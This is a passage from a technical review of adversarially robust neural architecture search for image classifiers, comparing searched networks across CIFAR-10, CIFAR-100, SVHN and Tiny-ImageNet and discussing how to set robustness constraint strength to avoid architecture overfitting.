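The 2022 conclusion relies on a comparison with WideResNet-34-12, a hand-designed network that beats DSARA by seven points under PGD20 on Tiny-ImageNet. But WideResNet-34-12 has many times DSARA's 4.5 million weights, and neither paper gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10. It may well be more robust than DSARA there too, in which case its lead on Tiny-ImageNet would be due to its size rather than to DSARA transferring poorly.

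The two searched architectures appear to be the same network. They have the same weight count, and their results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN are identical to the hundredth of a percent. Yet DSARA's search ran for 30 epochs with attacks of up to 2/255, while ARNAS's ran for 50 with attacks of up to 8/255, and two separate searches would be very unlikely to give identical results. If the network is the same, the change in results on Tiny-ImageNet, where clean accuracy rose by almost 14 points, must come from the training or the measurement. The figures for P-DARTS, a search that doesn't aim for robustness, also changed between the papers.

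ARNAS's 50.00% accuracy under FGSM is suspicious. It implies that the network resists this attack on 92% of the images it classifies correctly, but it resists PGD20 on only 40%. For WideResNet-34-12, the shares are 53% and 48%. A gap as large as ARNAS's suggests that FGSM, a single-step attack, isn't working properly, perhaps because the network's gradient is misleading or because the test contains an error.

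The 2024 paper includes a similar case on CIFAR-10. ABanditNAS-10, another searched network, has 81.31% accuracy under FGSM, 50.51% under PGD20 and only 16.03% under AutoAttack. The researchers concluded that it was not really robust. The same caution should apply to their own FGSM result, and they do not report AutoAttack results on Tiny-ImageNet. Under PGD20, ARNAS is less robust than both WideResNet-34-12 and P-DARTS, so the only evidence for good transfer is its clean accuracy and a doubtful FGSM figure.

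P-DARTS is a fairer comparison than WideResNet because it is a small network and the papers test it on every dataset. The table below shows how far each robust architecture leads P-DARTS under PGD20. The last row is a later architecture from Feng and colleagues, who include researchers from the DSARA and ARNAS papers.

| Architecture | CIFAR-10 (points) | CIFAR-100 (points) | SVHN (points) | Tiny-ImageNet (points) |
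|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSARA | +4.6 | +3.7 | +4.9 | +0.3 |
| ARNAS | +4.6 | +3.7 | +2.4 | −1.3 |
| Feng and colleagues | +1.4 | Not tested | +2.1 | −7.0 |

All three beat P-DARTS on CIFAR-10, but two of them lose to it on Tiny-ImageNet, which at first sight strongly supports architecture overfitting. Lack of capacity is unlikely to be why ARNAS loses, because it has more weights than P-DARTS and needs more than twice as much computation.

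The third architecture casts doubt on that explanation. Feng and colleagues drew 1,000 random architectures from the DARTS space, scored each with a formula that uses only its untrained weights and 25 images, and trained the one with the highest score. This method had little opportunity to overfit CIFAR-10, yet the architecture it selected has the largest loss on Tiny-ImageNet. It also has a wide gap between FGSM (32.81%) and PGD20 (15.72%), as ARNAS does.

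Something about training or testing on Tiny-ImageNet may have affected both networks. The baseline ResNet-18 results on SVHN in all three papers also match those of Mok and colleagues to the hundredth of a percent, so the baseline P-DARTS figures may come from someone else's training runs too. If they do, the last column of the table compares training procedures as well as architectures.

Feng and colleagues found no such reversal on the full ImageNet, where they trained four robust architectures with a faster form of adversarial training. Their own architecture reached 11.96% accuracy under PGD20, AdvRush 10.74%, RACL 10.49% and CRoZe, another search that avoids training, 9.67%. The four rank in the same order on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, where these papers report 49.97%, 49.28%, 48.59% and 48.14%. But the CIFAR-10 gaps are small, and Mok and colleagues' own figure for AdvRush, 50.05%,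 would put it first.

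## Do other search methods show the same effect, and how should the strength be set?

No other published study appears to have run the same kind of test. AdvRush and DSRNA, two other robust searches, add a robustness measure to the search objective with a weight γ, so raising γ does roughly what lowering H does in RNAS. Of the two, only the AdvRush paper reports results for several values of γ, and only on CIFAR-10. Dong and colleagues likewise varied RACL's settings only on CIFAR-10. The evidence that a stricter robustness requirement hurts transfer therefore comes from one paper, by Qian and colleagues.

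### AdvRush and the curvature of the loss

AdvRush favours architectures whose loss is smooth around each image. For a small change δ to an image x, the loss is approximately

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\nabla L(x)^{\top}\delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}\nabla^2 L(x)\,\delta$$

The middle term is the slope of the loss at the image, and the last is the curvature of the loss there. When the loss curves strongly upward, it climbs faster the further the attacker moves. Mok and colleagues build on an earlier theoretical result that, among networks with the same clean loss, the loss under the worst attack grows with the curvature in the most curved direction. The result assumes the gradient points almost exactly in that direction.

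Curvature is expensive to compute, so they compare the gradient at two nearby points instead:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; L_{val}\big(w^*(\alpha),\alpha\big)+\gamma\,\big\|\nabla_x L(x+hz)-\nabla_x L(x)\big\|$$

Here z is a step of length one that follows the signs of the gradient, and h is 1.5. The supernet's weights train on clean images only. The search runs for 50 epochs without the penalty, then 10 more with it.

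The table shows what happened on CIFAR-10 when they varied γ, ran a new search for each value and adversarially trained the result.

| γ | Weights (millions) | Clean (%) | PGD20 (%) | PGD100 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.2 | 85.65 | 52.70 | 52.39 | 49.13 |
| 0.005 | 4.2 | 85.68 | 52.93 | 52.61 | 49.62 |
| 0.01 (default) | 4.2 | 87.30 | 53.07 | 52.80 | 50.04 |
| 0.02 | 3.8 | 83.15 | 53.42 | 53.19 | 49.60 |
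| 0.1 | 3.7 | 83.03 | 53.67 | 52.20 | 49.11 |

PGD20 accuracy rises with every increase in γ, but AutoAttack accuracy peaks at the default and then falls. The fall is only 0.93 points, or 1.3 standard errors, and each row comes from a single search. Clean accuracy drops by more than four points, which is much too large to be sampling error. Mok and colleagues found that a large γ made the validation loss rise sharply during the last ten epochs and disrupted the search.

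At the largest γ, increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowers accuracy by 1.47 points, but by about 0.3 points or less at the other settings. RNAS shows a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where the extra steps lower RNAS-L's accuracy by 1.15 points and RNAS-H's by 0.13. A strict requirement may produce networks that are harder to break with short attacks. Qian and colleagues used PGD20 for their sweep over H, so part of the steady improvement on CIFAR-10 could come from using a short attack, although RNAS-L also led under AutoAttack.

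The two strongest penalties also produced networks with about 10% and 12% fewer weights than the default. RNAS-L is smaller than RNAS-H by a similar proportion, which somewhat supports the idea that strict requirements remove capacity. However, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell in AdvRush and rose slightly in RNAS.

Mok and colleagues also tried replacing the curvature penalty with the loss on attacked images, which RNAS uses to update α. Their six searches with this loss gave networks with 2.1 to 3.0 million weights and PGD20 accuracies of 46% to 49%. At most two of the 16 operations in each pair of cells were separable convolutions, compared with seven to ten in the AdvRush cells. A loss on attacked images may therefore do little to stop a strict bound from reducing the number of convolutions.

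For the other datasets, they retrained only the default architecture. Their drawings show every operation in the other four architectures, so anyone could retrain those on CIFAR-100, without repeating the search, to test whether the effect extends beyond RNAS.

### DSRNA and its two robustness scores

Hosseini, Yang and Xie, in *DSRNA*, subtract a robustness score R from the validation loss:

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\sum_{i} L\big(w^*(\alpha),\alpha,x_i\big)-\gamma\,R\big(w^*(\alpha),\alpha,x_i\big)$$

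One version of R is a certified lower bound, which gives an attack size for each image below which no attack can change the network's answer. To calculate it, the search encloses each operation's output between two linear functions of its input, multiplies these limits by the operation's architecture parameter, and carries them through the network. The true safe distance may be larger because the limits are approximate. This search takes four GPU days.

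The other version takes 0.4 GPU days and uses the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output responds to each input value. For K outputs, N images and attacks of size at most ε, the score is

$$R=-\frac{\varepsilon}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|J_k(x_i)\big\|_q$$

where J_k is the row of the table for output k. When the attacker may change every colour value by up to ε, the norm is the sum of the row's absolute values. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has a response of 0.01, the sum is 30.7, and an attack of 8/255 can move the output by about 0.96. The formula treats the network as a straight line around each image, so it ignores the curvature that AdvRush penalises.

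Hosseini and colleagues set γ to 0.01 for both versions and report no results for other values. They transferred their architectures from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, where they limited attacks to 2/255. PC-DARTS-ADV, in the table below, is an earlier search that makes architectures robust to adversarial changes in α.

| Architecture | CIFAR-10, PGD100 (%) | ImageNet, PGD100 (%) | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack (%) | ImageNet, AutoAttack (%) |
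|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSRNA, certified bound | 59.93 | 45.39 | 59.24 | 44.05 |
| DSRNA, Jacobian | 59.47 | 43.79 | 59.11 | 43.81 |
| PC-DARTS-ADV | 56.83 | 46.59 | 55.29 | 41.79 |

The table is not good evidence that both DSRNA architectures lose their CIFAR-10 lead on ImageNet. They keep it under AutoAttack, which is usually the more reliable measure of robustness. They do lead on CIFAR-10 and trail on ImageNet under PGD100, which looks like architecture overfitting when taken alone.

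The accuracies are also hard to believe. The certified version has 3.5 million weights and no adversarial training, yet its reported accuracy is 97.4% on clean images and 59.2% under AutoAttack. That would make it slightly more robust than a ResNet-18 adversarially trained with 100 million synthetic images.

### Measures that work only for small attacks

*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* tests how well measures like these predict robustness. It uses all 6,466 distinct architectures in the search space that NAS-RobBench-201 also covers, with weights from ordinary training. For each architecture, it computes the size of the Jacobian and the largest curvature of the loss on ten batches of 256 images. It then compares the resulting rankings with rankings by accuracy under four attacks, at sizes from 0.1/255 to 8/255.

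Both measures tracked robustness well under FGSM and small versions of the other attacks. The agreement broke down as the attacks grew larger, especially under APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD in AutoAttack.

As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose an attack of t steps of 1/255 each raises network A's loss by 0.1t + 0.02t² and network B's by 0.2t.

| Attack size | Rise in loss, A | Rise in loss, B | More robust |
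|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.12 | 0.20 | A |
| 4/255 | 0.72 | 0.80 | A |
| 8/255 | 2.08 | 1.60 | B |

At the image itself, A has half the slope of B, so a Jacobian measure ranks A as more robust. That ranking is correct only for attacks smaller than 5/255. Adding curvature to the measure would correct the ranking in this example, but curvature can also change further from the image.

The breakdown may be less severe after adversarial training, because part of it could come from ranking networks that were trained without adversarial examples and whose accuracies under strong attack are all close to zero. Repeating the comparison with the adversarially trained networks in NAS-RobBench-201 would test this.

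A robustness measure that is reliable only for some architectures is safest when the search gives it a small weight. Among ordinary architectures, a better score usually means more robustness. A search that weights the score heavily ends up with extreme architectures, and some of these score well only because the measure is inaccurate for them. Improving the score further may then leave robustness unchanged or reduce it.

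*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* reports a local search guided by accuracy under FGSM at 1/255. The researchers then tested the architectures it found under other attacks of the same size. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

| Architecture | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | APGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible under each attack | 69.2 | 58.9 | 54.0 |
| Found by searching on FGSM accuracy | 69.1 | 48.3 | 23.2 |
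| Found by searching on clean accuracy | 64.0 | 41.2 | 18.7 |

Searching on FGSM accuracy came within 0.2 points of the best FGSM accuracy but fell 31 points short of the best accuracy against APGD, a stronger attack. It still did better than searching on clean accuracy.

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, had a similar result with an evolutionary search on CIFAR-10. They trained candidates without attacks and scored them with

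$$F=\frac{17\,C A}{C+16A}$$

where C is clean accuracy and A is the share of correctly classified images that survive FGSM. The factor of 16 favours clean accuracy, and they chose it after preliminary experiments. After ordinary training, their best network classified 44.8% of the test images correctly under FGSM, compared with 38.0% for the hand-picked network that the evolution started from. After adversarial training, it reached only 34.0% under AutoAttack, compared with about 40% for the starting network.

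The evolved network has eight times as many weights as the starting one, and Valentim and colleagues suspect that it needed a different training procedure. It was also more robust than the starting network when they limited the straight-line length of the perturbation instead. So although its success against FGSM did not carry over to the test that matters most, the result does not show that searching on FGSM always backfires.

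Their early runs also produced networks that gave almost every image the same label. Such a network can score well on A, just as one with a constant output can satisfy H = 0. They now penalise any network that assigns more than 90% of images to one class.

RNAS measures distortion under actual attacks instead of relying on slopes or curvature, but distortion on CIFAR-10 is still a proxy for robustness on other datasets. If it predicts that robustness only down to a certain level, lowering H below that level may not make the architecture more robust elsewhere, as with any proxy that is optimised too far.

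### Choosing between the two RNAS architectures

The published AutoAttack results show how the dataset affects the choice of H. Suppose an engineer has RNAS-H and RNAS-L and wants a robust network for SVHN or Tiny-ImageNet, but hasn't tested on either dataset.

| Dataset used for the choice | RNAS-H (%) | RNAS-L (%) | Architecture chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.54 | 52.34 | RNAS-L |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.29 | 27.37 | RNAS-H |
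| Average of both | 39.42 | 39.86 | RNAS-L |

RNAS-L, the architecture found under the stricter constraint, does better on CIFAR-10 than the other architecture but 1.37 points worse on SVHN and 1.20 points worse on Tiny-ImageNet. Someone choosing by CIFAR-10 alone would therefore pick the wrong one, while CIFAR-100 results would lead them to the better one. Averaging the two datasets still favours RNAS-L, because its lead on CIFAR-10 is larger than its deficit on CIFAR-100. When the network is meant for other data, results on the search dataset should therefore count for little or nothing in the final choice.

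Choosing the strength by CIFAR-100 results is not very reliable either. If RNAS-H really is 0.92 points better there, RNAS-L would still score higher on about 7% of fresh samples of 10,000 test images. Variation between searches and training runs would add to the risk of choosing wrongly.

### Tuning on a second dataset

The most direct remedy is to tune H on a second dataset. An engineer would run a search on CIFAR-10 for each of several values of H, retrain each resulting architecture on the second dataset, and keep the value that gives the highest AutoAttack accuracy on held-out images. The engineer would then use a third dataset to measure how well the chosen architecture transfers, because results on the second would be too optimistic after H was picked to do well there.

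This adds one adversarial training run per value of H, or several if the differences are small. The main weakness is that the best H depends on the dataset, as the sweep by Qian and colleagues showed. CIFAR-100 is convenient but closely resembles CIFAR-10, so choosing H on it may give a bound that is too strict for very different images. The second dataset should resemble the intended target more than it resembles the search dataset.

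### Searching on the target

Searching directly on the target dataset removes the transfer step. On Tiny-ImageNet, this changed which RNAS bound was better, so an engineer who can search directly may be able to use a stricter bound.

Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many training images as CIFAR-10 and four times as many pixels per image, so each epoch of the search takes roughly eight times as much computation. The engineer also has to choose H again, since the same value may not be equally strict on both datasets.

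In *ProARD*, Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025) let the user choose a balance between clean and robust accuracy after seeing the trade-offs, instead of fixing the strength in advance. They train one large network that contains more than 10¹⁹ smaller ones, then measure 2,000 of these to train a predictor of clean and robust accuracy. An evolutionary search uses the predictor to look for designs that no other design beats on both measures.

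Mousavi and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training each large network for a total of 660 epochs, but did not test whether a design from one dataset works on the other. On CIFAR-100, their larger design reached 25.9% accuracy under PGD20, slightly below the 26.5% of a standard ResNet-50 trained with an earlier method. They report no AutoAttack results, and their robustness predictions rely on PGD, so the choice of balance still depends on the attack.

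### Searching on several datasets or perturbations

A search could instead have to satisfy a bound on every one of several datasets:

$$\mathcal{F}(\alpha;\,w_d,\,\mathcal{D}_d)\le H_d\quad\text{for every dataset } d$$

Each dataset needs its own weights w_d and bound H_d, because distortion has a different scale on each. An architecture could no longer pass by suppressing only the distortions that matter for CIFAR-10. Each added dataset requires more compute, and if the bounds conflict, few good architectures may satisfy them all. No one seems to have tried this with RNAS.

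*Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* uses reinforcement learning to train a search program that shrinks a large network in different ways for different conditions. The program trains on many combinations of dataset, attack and starting network, then adapts to the target case. It scores each candidate on only 256 images, so at 50% accuracy the sampling error of a single score is about three percentage points. Many such scores can still guide the program, but one score can't distinguish designs as close as RNAS-H and RNAS-L.

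Other methods vary the strength or kind of perturbation. Gambella and colleagues describe WsrNAS, which searches for robustness over a wide range of attack strengths and takes about four GPU days. Ha, Kim and Hwang designed CRoZe (2023) to predict robustness to several kinds of perturbation without training the network. This variety should make it harder for an architecture to score well only because of a weakness in one attack.

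But even with varied attacks, the architecture can still overfit to CIFAR-10 if all the images come from it. NAS-OOD, another method in the survey by Gambella and colleagues, trains a generator to create images unlike those in the original data and searches for architectures that perform well on them. It targets changes of setting and style rather than adversarial attacks, so combining it with varied attacks would be a natural next step.

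### Stopping at the loosest bound near the best result

The cheapest option uses only the results from the search dataset. Instead of the setting with the highest robust accuracy, the engineer takes the loosest one whose accuracy is within a small tolerance s of the best:

$$H^*=\max\{H:\;A(H)\ge A_{\max}-s\}$$

Here A(H) is the robust accuracy of the architecture found under bound H. One standard error of the difference is a reasonable value for s.

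The rule works well on the AdvRush sweep, where a smaller γ is the looser setting. The highest PGD20 accuracy is 53.67%, at γ = 0.1, with a standard error of 0.71 points, so any setting with at least 52.96% qualifies. The smallest qualifying γ is 0.01, with 53.07%; γ = 0.005 falls just short at 52.93%. The rule therefore selects 0.01, the default, which also has the best clean and AutoAttack accuracy in the sweep.

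The rule would not have helped with RNAS-H and RNAS-L. It would still have chosen RNAS-L, which leads on CIFAR-10 by 1.80 points under AutoAttack, or 2.5 standard errors. To pick RNAS-H, the engineer would need a tolerance of at least 1.80 points, and nothing in the CIFAR-10 results justifies one that large. The rule protects against tightening the bound for a negligible gain, but it doesn't show when a real gain on CIFAR-10 comes with worse results on other datasets.

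A minimum clean accuracy is a useful addition, and Gambella and colleagues include one in their general formulation of robust search. In the AdvRush sweep, a minimum of 85% would have excluded the two strongest penalties. In RNAS, it would have excluded RNAS-H rather than RNAS-L, which has the higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. For a network meant for other data, neither safeguard replaces retraining the candidates on a second dataset.
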